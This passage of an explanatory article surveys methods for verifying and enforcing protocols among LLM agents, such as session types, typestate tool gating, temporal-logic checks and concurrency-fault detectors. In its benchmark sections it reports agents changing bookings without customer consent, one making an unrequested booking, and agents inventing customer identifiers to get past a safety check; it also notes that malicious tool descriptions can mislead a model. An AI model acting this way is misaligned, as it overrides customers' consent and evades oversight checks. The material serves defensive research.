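if yes            they exchange the book and the price
```

Projection onto the buyer turns the first line into "send title" and omits the second, which doesn't involve the buyer. Projection onto the seller turns the first line into "receive title". Every arrow produces both a send and its matching receive, so a programmer can't write one without the other. The buyer also has to send its decision, because whether the seller hands over the book depends on it.

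### Why a model can't be type-checked

A type checker works because a program's text determines what the program can do. A language model has no such text, and its next message depends on billions of numerical weights and usually on a random draw. A system prompt that lists the permitted steps makes them more likely but doesn't rule out others.

One approach, used by ZipperGen, is to let ordinary code decide the order of messages. The code calls the model at fixed points, gives it inputs and checks that its answer has the declared type. A proof can then cover everything except what happens inside the model call, whichever model is used. Concordat instead lets the model choose its next step, but has software enforce the protocol while the conversation runs.

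### How ZipperGen describes a workflow

Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, define a small language for workflows that involve several agents. ZipperGen is their open-source Python implementation. A workflow P takes one of six forms:

| Form | Notation |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | ε |
| A sends x, and B stores it as y | msg A(x) → B(y) |
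| A computes y from x | act A : y = f(x) |
| One workflow after another | P₁ ; P₂ |
| Choice | if c@B then P₁ else P₂ |
| Loop | while c@B do P₁ exit P₂ |

The computation f can be a model call, a tool call or a decision by a person. The notation c@B means that agent B owns the choice, so only B evaluates the condition c, using its own data.

Message sequence charts, a notation standardised by the International Telecommunication Union, give these forms a precise meaning. Each agent has a vertical line that shows its steps from top to bottom, and arrows between the lines show messages. In a valid chart, every received message has a sender, the sent and received contents match, and no step depends on itself through a chain of other steps. Each chart shows one run, so a workflow with a single two-way choice and no loops has two charts.

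In the main example, a Planner decides whether its plan needs a review:

```
Planner        makes a plan, decides whether it needs review
if needs_review @ Planner:
    Planner  → Reviewer        plan
    Reviewer   writes a critique
    Reviewer → Orchestrator    critique
else:
    Planner    records that nobody reviewed the plan
Planner  → Executor            plan
Executor       carries out the plan
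Executor → Orchestrator        result
Orchestrator   writes a summary from critique and result
```

The Reviewer is a person. The Orchestrator, despite its name, only combines the results, and its critique is "no review" unless it receives another.

The Planner sends the plan to the Executor without waiting for the Reviewer, so the critique can change the summary but can't stop the Executor from carrying out a bad plan. An author who wants approval first can put the Executor's work after the Reviewer's answer, and projection will preserve that order.

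### How an early message can strand the run

Each pair of agents exchanges messages through two queues, one for each direction, and each queue keeps its messages in order. The simplest Orchestrator would read whichever message arrived first. Suppose the Planner asks for a review, and the Executor finishes before the Reviewer has opened the plan. The Orchestrator then reads the Executor's result before the Reviewer's critique. In every permitted run with a review, it reads the critique first, so nothing the agents do afterwards can make this run permitted.

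The Orchestrator could set the result aside, but only the Planner has the information about whether a critique is coming. If the Orchestrator waited and the Planner had skipped the review, the wait would never end. If it didn't wait, it might write "no review" in the summary and leave a real critique unread.

Projection therefore adds a control message. For each choice, ZipperGen finds the other agents that take part in either branch, and the owner sends each of them the outcome. Here those agents are the Reviewer and the Orchestrator:

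```
Planner        make plan
               if it needs review:
                   send TRUE to Reviewer and Orchestrator
                   send plan to Reviewer
               otherwise:
                   send FALSE to Reviewer and Orchestrator
                   record that nobody reviewed the plan
               send plan to Executor

Reviewer       receive TRUE or FALSE from Planner
               if TRUE: receive plan, write critique,
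                        send critique to Orchestrator

Executor       receive plan, carry it out,
               send result to Orchestrator

Orchestrator   receive TRUE or FALSE from Planner
               if TRUE: receive critique from Reviewer
               receive result from Executor
               write summary
```

If the Executor finishes early, its result stays in the queue until the Orchestrator has read the critique. After FALSE, the Orchestrator reads the result without reading a critique first. The Executor does the same thing in both cases, so it needs no control message. Control messages have a reserved type, so agents can't confuse them with ordinary messages.

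Some workflows can't run correctly without control messages. Suppose agent A tosses a coin until it gets tails, and agent B has to take one step for each toss. B can't see the coin, so A must send B a signal every time. With n agents, each decision adds at most n − 1 control messages, and ordinary code sends them without calling a model.

Multiparty session types usually reject a choice if an agent that isn't involved in it would have to behave differently in the two branches. ZipperGen instead sends such agents the outcome, so every workflow in its language has a projection.

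### The theorem and its assumptions

Bollig and colleagues prove that the projected programs can't deadlock. Let M record what each agent has done so far, and let M ≤ M′ mean that each agent's record in M is the beginning of its record in M′. Then:

```
For every well-typed workflow and every partial run M
of its projected programs, there is a complete run M′
of those programs such that M ≤ M′.
```

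The agents can still finish, whatever has happened so far. A second theorem is that removing the control messages from all complete runs of the projected programs leaves exactly the runs that the original workflow permits.

"Well-typed" mainly means that the sender and receiver of each message agree on the number and types of values it contains. The theorem also assumes that queues deliver messages in order and that every loop ends. It doesn't cover a model call that never returns, and the researchers leave timeouts to future work. The theorem guarantees only that the agents can finish. They still wouldn't finish if the computer never gave the Executor any processing time.

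A workflow's author can often make sure that a loop ends. In another of the paper's examples, two models compare their diagnoses of a patient until they agree or a counter reaches a fixed number of rounds. If they still disagree at that point, the workflow returns "unknown".

### How the proof works

The proof covers the six forms one at a time. A sequence P₁ ; P₂ is the difficult case, because agents move from the first part to the second at different times. In the example, the Executor may have finished its work in the second part while the Reviewer is still in the first. The "Zipper lemma" shows that the agents still in the first part can always complete it without disturbing what the others have done in the second.

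An agent moves on only after finishing the first part, which includes sending every message it had to send there. The agents still in the first part therefore never wait for a message that an agent failed to send before leaving. Their remaining steps come after everything they have done so far and can't alter earlier events.

For a choice, the owner's record determines the branch, and the control messages give all participants the same outcome. The same argument then applies inside that branch and, for a loop, to each round. Applying the lemma to a whole workflow, with nothing after it, gives the deadlock theorem.

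The researchers formalised all their definitions in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and Lean verified all the results. This verification covers the mathematical language but not ZipperGen's Python code, which closely follows the same structure but could still have a bug that causes a deadlock.

### A valid workflow with the wrong answer

The theorem holds whether or not the models' outputs are correct. If the Planner wrongly decides that a dangerous plan needs no review, the agents will still carry it out, with their messages in the correct order.

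A small experiment shows the difference. ZipperGen can have a model write a workflow during a run, then check, project and execute it. Bollig and colleagues asked models to divide this calculation among three calculator agents:

```
(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x)
```

When x is 3, the calculation divides by zero, and the instructions defined the whole result as 0 in that case. Each model had five runs with x = 2 and five with x = 3. If the checks rejected a workflow, the model received the error and could try again, up to eight attempts in all.

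| Model | Workflows accepted, out of 10 | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B and 14B | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 wrote a workflow that passed the checks on the first attempt every time, but four of its ten results were wrong. The incorrect workflows replaced only the division with 0, so the whole calculation gave −10. Newer models would probably apply the rule correctly more often, but the checks accept either reading of it.

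### Concordat: offering only the legal tools

In ZipperGen, the workflow fixes who sends what to whom. A customer-service agent needs more freedom, since nobody can list in advance everything customers will ask. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) lets the model choose its next action but limits the options. The idea comes from typestate, a method from the 1980s in which the operations available on an object depend on its state. For example, a program can read from a file only while the file is open.

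With Concordat, a developer writes the agent as a Python class, a template for objects, and marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. A refund agent might have these states:

| State | Legal step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Verify the customer's identity | Verified or denied |
| Verified | Propose a refund | Awaiting approval |
| Awaiting approval | A person approves or rejects it | Refunded or denied |

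"Refunded" and "denied" are final states. As soon as the developer defines the class, Concordat checks that the agent can reach every state from the start. It also checks that the agent can reach a final state from every other state, which rules out dead ends in the protocol.

On each turn, Concordat gives the model only the tools allowed in the current state. At the start, the model has no tool for proposing a refund, so a customer can't persuade it to use one. If the model calls that tool by name anyway, Concordat returns an error before the tool's code runs. Concordat also disables parallel tool calls, so each call starts from the state that the previous one left. The model can request a person's approval but can't supply it.

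In the first live run, this led one model to treat an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then explained the changing list in the system prompt and added the currently allowed actions to the end of each tool result.

*Strabo* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for protocols between agents. An adapter computes which actions an agent may currently take, and the developer's code selects one.

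Concordat also limits tokens and tool calls. When one agent hands work to another, the library takes the second agent's allowance out of the first agent's budget, so they can't both use it. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent could increase its own budget by handing one over. The bug, which a later version fixed, shows that such a guarantee depends on the code that enforces it.

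### Extending an agent without bypassing its rules

Developers often extend existing classes. Suppose one team writes `RefundAgent`, and another extends it as `FastRefundAgent` with a tool, `instant_refund`, that leads straight to "refunded". Concordat rejects the new class when the second team defines it, and reports in the error message that the original agent reaches "refunded" only through the identity check, the proposal and the approval.

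To test an extension, Concordat considers every possible run of the new agent and ignores the steps that the original lacks. The remaining steps must be a sequence that the original allows. Whenever the new agent enters one of the original's states, the original must also be able to be in that state at that point:

```
new agent's run                       instant_refund
new agent's state                     refunded
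steps shared with the original        none
original's state after those steps    start
                                      → rejected

new agent's run                       verify, check order, propose
new agent's state                     awaiting approval
steps shared with the original        verify, propose
original's state after those steps    awaiting approval
                                      → accepted
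```

The number of states is finite, so software can check every combination. A step that required a person's decision in the original must also require one in the extension. The rule covers only the order of steps, so it wouldn't detect a new version of the identity check that accepted everyone.

### Customers who resist confirming

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The simulated customers normally cooperate, but for this test they answered the first request to confirm each change with a refusal such as "just do it and stop asking". They said yes only if the agent asked again, so an agent could complete every task by asking twice.

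The standard agent always had all its tools, and its prompt contained the policy. The Concordat agent had two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It could look things up in either state but could change bookings only in "confirmed". A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved it to "confirmed", and any other customer message moved it back to "chatting".

| Model | Agent | Runs passed | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
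|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 22 of 50 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 105 of 128 | 0 |

The Haiku figures combine three rounds of the tasks, excluding some runs that the researcher lost to a usage limit. Neither difference in task success is statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a modest drop.

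In one task, a customer wanted cheaper seats for a family and refused to confirm. The standard agent, running on gpt-4.1, made a new booking the customer had never requested and later changed the original one too. The Concordat agent explained that it needed a clear "yes", described the change again, received the confirmation and made the one correct change.

The pressure seems to matter a great deal. With cooperative customers, the standard agent on Haiku made every change directly after an explicit "yes". A partial run with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 also had no violations, but its customers were cooperative too, so it doesn't show how the strongest models behave under pressure.

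τ-bench's own scores missed many of the violations. In the first Haiku round under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still earned full reward. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, and the customers had usually wanted the change that the agent made.

Concordat's restrictions also caused some failures. In 13 Haiku runs, the standard agent passed and the Concordat agent failed. In 11 of those runs, repeated refusals led the Concordat agent to hand the customer over to a person. Sikaroudi therefore added instructions to ask again instead. In the later test with gpt-4.1, the Concordat agent transferred 7 customers and the standard agent transferred 11. But the model had also changed, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions helped.

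### What counts as a yes

Concordat has zero violations by design, because its gate and the violation count use the same test for "yes". The informative results are the standard agent's violations and the similar task success. Sikaroudi read the customer messages before 49 of the standard agent's unconfirmed changes. In 47 cases, the customer was pushing back or had confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer had said "go ahead", which many people would accept as consent.

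The gate would also open for a reply such as "Yes, but not that one", which contains the keyword but doesn't consent to the proposed change. Once the gate is open, the agent can use any tool that changes bookings until the customer's next message, so it could describe one change and make another. A button that confirms one exact change would avoid both problems, and Sikaroudi recommends this kind of structured confirmation for real use.

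*XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the keyword test would have wrongly opened Concordat's gate. A customer wanted to change a passenger's name from Mei Lee to Mei Garcia. The agent asked whether Mei's date of birth was still correct. The customer replied, "Yes. No other changes needed. Just update the name." The agent then changed the booking. *XFlow* counts this as a violation because the customer had confirmed the date of birth but hadn't explicitly confirmed the change.

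XFlow combines checks before a run with enforcement during it. A workflow is a readable document with short blocks of code. A compiler turns it into a typed intermediate representation and checks, for example, that every step the workflow refers to exists and that each agent writes only the values it is allowed to write. The compiler doesn't predict what a model will write. During the run, an agent's output starts as "proposed". It becomes "validated" after checks on its form and "committed" once it has any approval it needs. Later steps can rely only on committed output.

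On τ³-bench, a later version of the same benchmark, XFlow increased compliance with company policy in all six combinations of model and field. The largest rise, from 63.7% to 100%, was for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on telecom tasks. Changes in task success ranged from −2.3 to +4.1 points. Compliance reached 100% in only three of the six, perhaps because the protocols left some rules for the model to interpret.

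### Proofs about tool calls

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) translates MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, into the π-calculus, a mathematical notation for processes that exchange messages, to examine what can be proved about it. The translation exposes gaps in the protocol. For example, MCP has no standard field for declaring that one tool depends on another, as when a bank needs its agent to check a balance before transferring money.

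The paper also argues that MCP lacks a machine-readable mark for tools that need approval. MCP's annotations are a weak basis for a proof, because they are only as reliable as the server that supplies them. Schlapbach's extension, MCP+, requires servers to declare whether a tool writes or deletes data. Such a tool then follows this process:

```
receive call → wait for approval → yes: run the tool
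                                   no:  report "cancelled"
```

The theorem that approval always comes before execution follows directly from this definition. It does not protect against a server that falsely labels a deletion tool as read-only. The proofs cover only one agent and one server, and they have not been machine-checked. Schlapbach leaves deadlock among several agents to future work.

According to another of the paper's theorems, a tool's description can't inject harmful instructions if software treats the description as text and never runs it as code. The proof misses the real danger, which is that a malicious description can still mislead the model when it reads the text to choose a tool.

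### Why a participant would follow the protocol

All these guarantees assume that each participant runs software that follows the protocol. An agent from another company may have reasons to break it. Gopinathan and colleagues designed Pact to include those reasons in the description of the interaction. In their version of the book sale, the seller can choose any price, and the buyer is free to accept or refuse it. The protocol also states that the buyer values the book's quality, which depends on neither agent's choices. These additions turn the protocol into a game in the mathematical sense, so an agent can work out whether taking part is in its interest.

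In their analysis, the seller knows the book's quality and the buyer sees only the price. A naive buyer takes a high price as a sign of high quality. A seller who expects this will charge a high price for any book, and a buyer who foresees this will rely less on the price. The buyer can therefore get a bad deal even if every message arrives in the right order. Pact is still preliminary, and its designers have not yet formally defined its semantics or proved that its translation into games is correct.

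## How the behaviour of the whole system is checked

Proofs about the order of messages do not show that the agents reach the right result. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives an example of a trip-booking system that fails even though every agent does its own job properly. A flight agent reads in a shared record that the customer leaves on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting the booking request. Meanwhile, the customer changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The flight agent then books a flight for 14 June, even though it read the record correctly, its request was valid and no software failed.

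A check on the whole system can examine the plan, the recorded run (the trace), the final state, or how well any of these matches the original request. The plan lists the steps and the information each one needs, and here it was sound. The trace records what each agent read and did, and when, so it shows that the date changed before the agent booked. The final state is a trip record with 21 June and a ticket for 14 June. Comparing the dates reveals the mistake but not its cause. A final state can also look right after a bad run, as when τ-bench gave full reward to agents that had changed bookings without the customer's consent.

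A separate check must compare the outcome with the original request. If the customer had asked for 28 June and an agent had recorded 21 June, a ticket for 21 June would be wrong even though it matched every record in the system.

### Before a run: whether each step has what it needs

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks plans with Lean, the proof language that Bollig and colleagues used for ZipperGen. Each plan is a typed workflow graph, like those in COVENANT. Lean4Agent's three layers deal with structure, meaning and the recorded run.

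The structural layer looks for faults such as missing inputs and steps that the agent can't reach. The semantic layer gives each step preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends. A language model writes both from the step's instruction. Lean then checks that the inputs and earlier steps supply every precondition. A workflow for repairing software might have these conditions:

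```
step         needs                         should produce
find_bug     bug report                    cause of the bug
write_fix    cause of the bug              fix, details of the fix
verify_fix   fix, details of the fix       verdict
```

In one workflow of this kind, every step ran in a fresh context, but the instructions repeatedly referred to earlier work. The step `verify_fix` needed details of the fix that were missing from its context. Lean4Agent reported this gap before anyone ran the workflow.

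The semantic layer rests on an assumption that the researchers call LLMExec. For any step s and any context Π, which here means the set of conditions that hold at that point:

```
if Π satisfies the preconditions of s,
then running s in Π can produce a context Π′
that satisfies the postconditions of s
```

The assumption is only about what can happen, so a pass means that every step could succeed if the earlier ones did. The check doesn't estimate how likely that is. A workflow that fails may still give the right answer, for example if a model works out the missing information.

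The third layer tests the assumption on a recorded run by checking which postconditions held. Lean evaluates the exact ones, such as whether a value fits a JSON schema. Ordinary programs test some others, and a language model judges those stated only in prose. In a run on a bug in Django, this layer traced the failure to `verify_fix`, which had accepted the fix even though some tests still failed.

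To test the semantic layer, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked three workflows at random that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five models:

| Benchmark | Success with passing workflows | Success with failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

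With so few workflows, part of the gap may come from other differences between them. For example, the programming workflows that passed also tended to have better retry loops.

Many of the faults lay in the relations between steps. Of 40 workflows for the questions about papers, 21 failed the check. When the researchers removed the conditions that apply to the whole graph, only 8 still failed. One common fault was judging the options in a multiple-choice question one after another, with earlier judgements visible, when the task required a single or independent judgement.

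Because a model writes the conditions, the researchers reviewed all 1,460 of them for the 12 workflows in the test. They found 36 errors (2.5%), mostly conditions that were too lenient, and correcting them changed no verdict. The diagnosis from the third layer also helped models repair workflows. When models revised the workflow for 20 questions about papers, all of which the agents had first answered incorrectly, the share solved was about 7 percentage points higher with the diagnosis than without it.

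### Before a run: comparing a workflow with its source

Lean4Agent checks whether a workflow is consistent, but a consistent workflow can still omit a rule from the company's handbook. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* describes ARTIC, a compiler that turns a written procedure into steps that exchange named results, called artifacts. ARTIC then compares the outcome with the original text.

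Ordinary code does the first part of the check. Where several paths lead to the same step, each path must supply compatible types for everything the step reads. Suppose a clinic's procedure requires an agent to retrieve the medical record if a patient's risk score is high. The next instruction, for all patients, is to cross-check their recent use of care, which also requires the record:

```
high risk    retrieve record → cross-check    record available
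low risk                       cross-check    record missing
```

The compiler reports the mismatch. The workflow must either retrieve the record on both paths or do the cross-check without it.

A language model then compares the meaning of the workflow and the prose, one small piece at a time. If the compiler split one written step into two, the model first checks whether the artifact between them contains what the rest of the procedure relies on, then checks each half.

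With help from software, the model also chooses cases in which changing one condition should change the outcome. It simulates each case twice, once with the written procedure and once with the compiled workflow, and the compiler compares the two paths. In one case, someone who wasn't entitled to refer patients had sent a referral with a good reason. The compiled workflow checked only that a referral existed, so the two paths diverged and the compiler could restore the missing condition.

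The researchers tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 fields, including customer service and patient intake. Three models solved 56% of the cases on average with the written procedures and 84% with the compiled workflows. Programs that a coding agent wrote from the same procedures solved about 73%. Leaving out the comparison with the source lowered the share of cases solved by 16 percentage points. Results also became more repeatable. For the medical procedure, the chance that all ten runs were correct rose from 16% to about 72%.

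Compilation didn't always help. On warehouse inspections, Qwen3-235B scored 80% with the written procedure and 50% with the compiled one. The comparison with the source also depends on a model's judgement throughout, so if the model misreads the procedure the same way in both simulations, the two will agree and the error will remain.

### During a run: tests written by the planner

Checks before a run can't cover what a model will actually write. In VeriMAP, the system that Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025) present in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the planner therefore writes tests for each subtask when it divides the work. A worker sees its own subtask and inputs but not the overall task, so the tests have to express what the rest of the plan needs from it. For a worker that must summarise a report's key claim, they might be:

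```
Python   assert isinstance(output["key_claim"], str)
prose    "The text gives one claim and doesn't
          summarise every paragraph."
```

A Python interpreter runs the first test, and a language model judges the second. If either test fails, the worker receives the reason and can try again, up to a default total of three attempts. If the worker still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again.

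The researchers compared VeriMAP with simpler arrangements. GPT-4.1 did the planning in each team, and the much weaker GPT-4o mini did the work:

| Arrangement | Questions across documents | Short programs | Hard programming | School mathematics | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 68.4% | 90.2% | 36.5% | 91.8% | 40.8% |
| Team without checks | 67.0% | 78.9% | 28.4% | 57.2% | 21.4% |
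| Team with a general model checker | 77.6% | 89.0% | 28.4% | 87.0% | 29.0% |
| Team with the planner's tests | 78.2% | 93.9% | 40.5% | 93.6% | 41.2% |

The general checker could use only the subtask's instruction and inputs. Specific tests did much better than the general checker on hard programming and olympiad problems, but on the olympiad problems the team using them only matched GPT-4.1 working alone.

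Other planners gave mixed results. With o3 as planner, VeriMAP solved 68.4% of the olympiad problems, compared with 58.6% for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP answered 64.6% of the cross-document questions, compared with 79.0% for the team with the general checker and 84.4% for Sonnet alone. Nearly all the tests on that benchmark were written in prose, so a model had to judge whether the output passed.

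The planner's own misreadings are harder to catch, because the same model writes the plan and the tests. If it takes 03/04/2027 to mean 4 March, its tests will reject a worker that correctly uses 3 April.

### During a run: checks between negotiators

Agents from different companies have no common planner to write tests for them. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) instead place software between the agents to check each A2A message before delivery. For example, the bargaining rules require turn numbers to rise by one and the deadline to stay fixed. The software returns an invalid message to its sender.

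In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 points per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values:

```
best split    all of A to one, all of B to the other    200 + 200 = 400
even split    50 units of each to both                  150 + 150 = 300
```

An even split sounds fair but achieves only 75% of the best total. Two Llama models each ran 30 negotiations in every condition. The last two columns cover only negotiations that ended in agreement:

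| Model and messages | Agreements | Average share of best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prose | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, prose | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
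| Llama 4 Scout, fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The 90% figure should be about 97%, because the scoring program missed two agreements. With a fixed format, every negotiation succeeded whether or not the software checked the messages. The checks made the smaller model's results more consistent, but the change for Llama 4 Scout is small enough to be due to chance.

In one set of auctions, checking only who won would have missed a difference between two models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.1. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, a rule under which agents do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. With both models, the item always went to the agent that valued it most, but the winner bid its true value in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout and in only 1 of 30 with Llama 3.1. The software couldn't detect this difference either, because an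 agent's valuation is private. If an agent values an item at 90, its bid of 100 is a valid message, but it will overpay if a rival bids 95.

A third task, in which three agents divided up five jobs, succeeded once in 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao used up their quota of model calls before they could try the checks on it. They also didn't measure how much time or how many tokens the checks take.

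### When blocking a step doesn't save the task

After a check blocks a bad action, the agent still has to find a better one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment on τ-bench by Sah, Srivastava and colleagues. Software blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they often invented customer identifiers to get past the check, were refused again and never finished the task.

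That experiment used two fairly small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures. Concordat's restrictions caused no significant loss of task success on the same benchmark. The survey also describes Agent-C, which steers a model towards a permitted tool call instead of only refusing the forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Developers should therefore measure how many tasks end both safely and correctly, as well as how many bad actions the software stops.

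### After a run: rules about the whole record

Some violations are visible only across several steps. An agent may read a private file, reformat the data and email the result, with each action acceptable by itself. AgentVerify, which Fang (2026) introduces in *AgentVerify*, expresses rules about such sequences in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold always, next or eventually. Two of its 23 rule templates amount to:

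```
always   a high-risk tool call comes right after a person's approval
never    the agent deletes something and later sends an email
```

AgentVerify represents the harness as a finite-state machine, a set of states with permitted moves between them. It treats the language model as an oracle that can make any permitted move. A model checker can search every path through the machine. If a rule holds on every path, it holds whichever moves the language model makes, provided the machine describes the harness correctly.

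The experiment tested something narrower, which was whether different checkers could find violations in particular runs. Fang built 15 scenarios with violations and paired each with a safe version:

| Checker | Violations missed, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Temporal rules, applied to the whole record | 2 |
| Conditions before and after each action | 3 |
| Simple rules, applied during the run | 8 |
| Temporal rules for separate parts, then combined | 11 |
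| Temporal rules, applied during the run | 14 |

The live monitor missed so many violations because they spanned more steps than its time window. The top two results aren't significantly different. The test also favoured the temporal rules, since each scenario came with the relevant rule from AgentVerify's own library.

Somebody has to write the rules. AgentVerify can translate them from English into formulas. All the formulas in its test were valid, but it identified the right kind of rule and subject in only 87% of 23 cases. Dantas and colleagues report that when GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did the harder task of translating planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of its translations had valid syntax but only 24.8% had the correct meaning.

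### After a run: finding a lost update

Khan uses the record to find faults of timing, such as the change of date between the flight agent's read and its booking.

Suppose a shop has 10 lamps in stock and two agents each record a sale:

```
time 1   agent A reads     stock = 10
time 2   agent B reads     stock = 10
time 3   agent A writes    stock = 7     after selling 3
time 4   agent B writes    stock = 8     after selling 2
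```

The shop has 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 lamps left, but the database says 8. B has overwritten A's change, which database researchers call a lost update. Both subtractions are correct and both messages are valid. Nothing about the number 8 looks wrong, so someone who saw only the final state would have to count the lamps. The record shows the fault directly:

```
B's read < A's write < B's write       2 < 3 < 4
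value B read ≠ value A wrote           10 ≠ 7
```

A detector can search the record for every pair of operations that meets both conditions. Khan defines three other faults. A tool may disappear after an agent chooses it but before the agent uses it, an agent may build on a plan that another has withdrawn, or tool calls may take effect in the wrong order. Khan used the program verifier Verus to prove that the detectors find every fault that meets one of the four definitions and report nothing else.

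The proof assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input. Real models' outputs vary, so the record can show that an agent worked from an old value, but not always that the new value would have changed its action. The detectors also need a log of every relevant read, which current orchestrators generally don't keep.

Lost updates occur in real software. Khan reproduced one that users had reported in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, agents acted on outdated values in 1%, 35% or 100% of cases, depending on the kind of work. The lowest and highest figures come from workloads designed to produce them, so they don't show how common the fault is.

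Finding a fault afterwards doesn't undo its effects, such as a ticket already issued, so prevention is better when the overhead is acceptable. Checking that an operation's inputs were still current added about 8% to token use on one workload. Locks raised token use by a factor of up to 1.6 with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### What each method covers

| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it misses |
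|---|---|---|---|
| Lean4Agent, before a run | Inputs and earlier steps supply each step's stated needs | Each model step can succeed, and the stated conditions are right | Errors within a step, or a plan for the wrong task |
| ARTIC, before a run | Every path supplies the types that each step reads | A model compares the workflow with its source correctly | Cases nobody simulated, and misreadings common to both simulations |
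| VeriMAP, during a run | Every accepted result passed the planner's tests | The planner understood the task, and the model judges prose tests correctly | Requirements the planner left out or misread |
| Negotiation checks, during a run | Delivered messages obey the stated rules | Message fields can express the rules | Poor deals and untruthful bids in valid messages |
| AgentVerify, on a recorded run | The recorded events satisfy the chosen rules | The log is complete and the rules are right | Other possible runs, and rules nobody wrote |
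| Khan's detectors, after a run | They find every fault of four defined kinds in the record | The log is complete, and models give the same output for the same input | Wrong values that don't result from timing |

All of these methods except ARTIC test the system against conditions that somebody has already extracted from the request. Even ARTIC compares a workflow with a written procedure rather than with what a particular customer wanted.

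### Why several agents are harder to verify

None of these experiments examined every possible combination of several agents' actions. An agent with 10 possible states is easy to check, but six such agents can have up to 1,000,000 joint states. By contrast, Dantas and colleagues cite a tool called AgentProof that checks a single workflow graph of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.

The survey gives the exact effect on model checking for CTL and CTL*, two temporal logics that can describe all possible futures or only some of them. With the rule held fixed and the difficulty measured by the size of the agents' descriptions, the results are:

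```
one agent                          polynomial time
several agents running together    PSPACE-complete
```

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest among them. The survey calls the second problem "strictly harder" than the first, but that holds only if some problems in PSPACE can't be solved in polynomial time, which nobody has proved. The result also describes the worst case, so many systems may still be easy to check.

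Questions about strategy, such as whether two agents can together force a sale whatever a third does, can be harder still. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) can express these questions. If every agent can see the whole state, software can answer them in time polynomial in the size of the rule and of the joint game, though the joint game can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If agents see only part of the state but remember everything they have seen, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly in every case.

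Dantas and colleagues consider this the realistic case, since agents can't see each other's reasoning. But the theorem assumes unlimited memory. An agent's context is limited, so the theorem may not apply directly to agents whose harness stores only a fixed amount.

The survey counts only two studies as verifying several agents, AgentVerify and a system for allocating work among manufacturing robots. Both reduce the team to a single machine, which makes checking easier but can leave out the overlapping reads and writes that caused the lost update. Developers can also avoid the search by restricting how agents interact. ZipperGen's proof covers every well-typed workflow in its language, so developers don't have to search the joint states for deadlocks.
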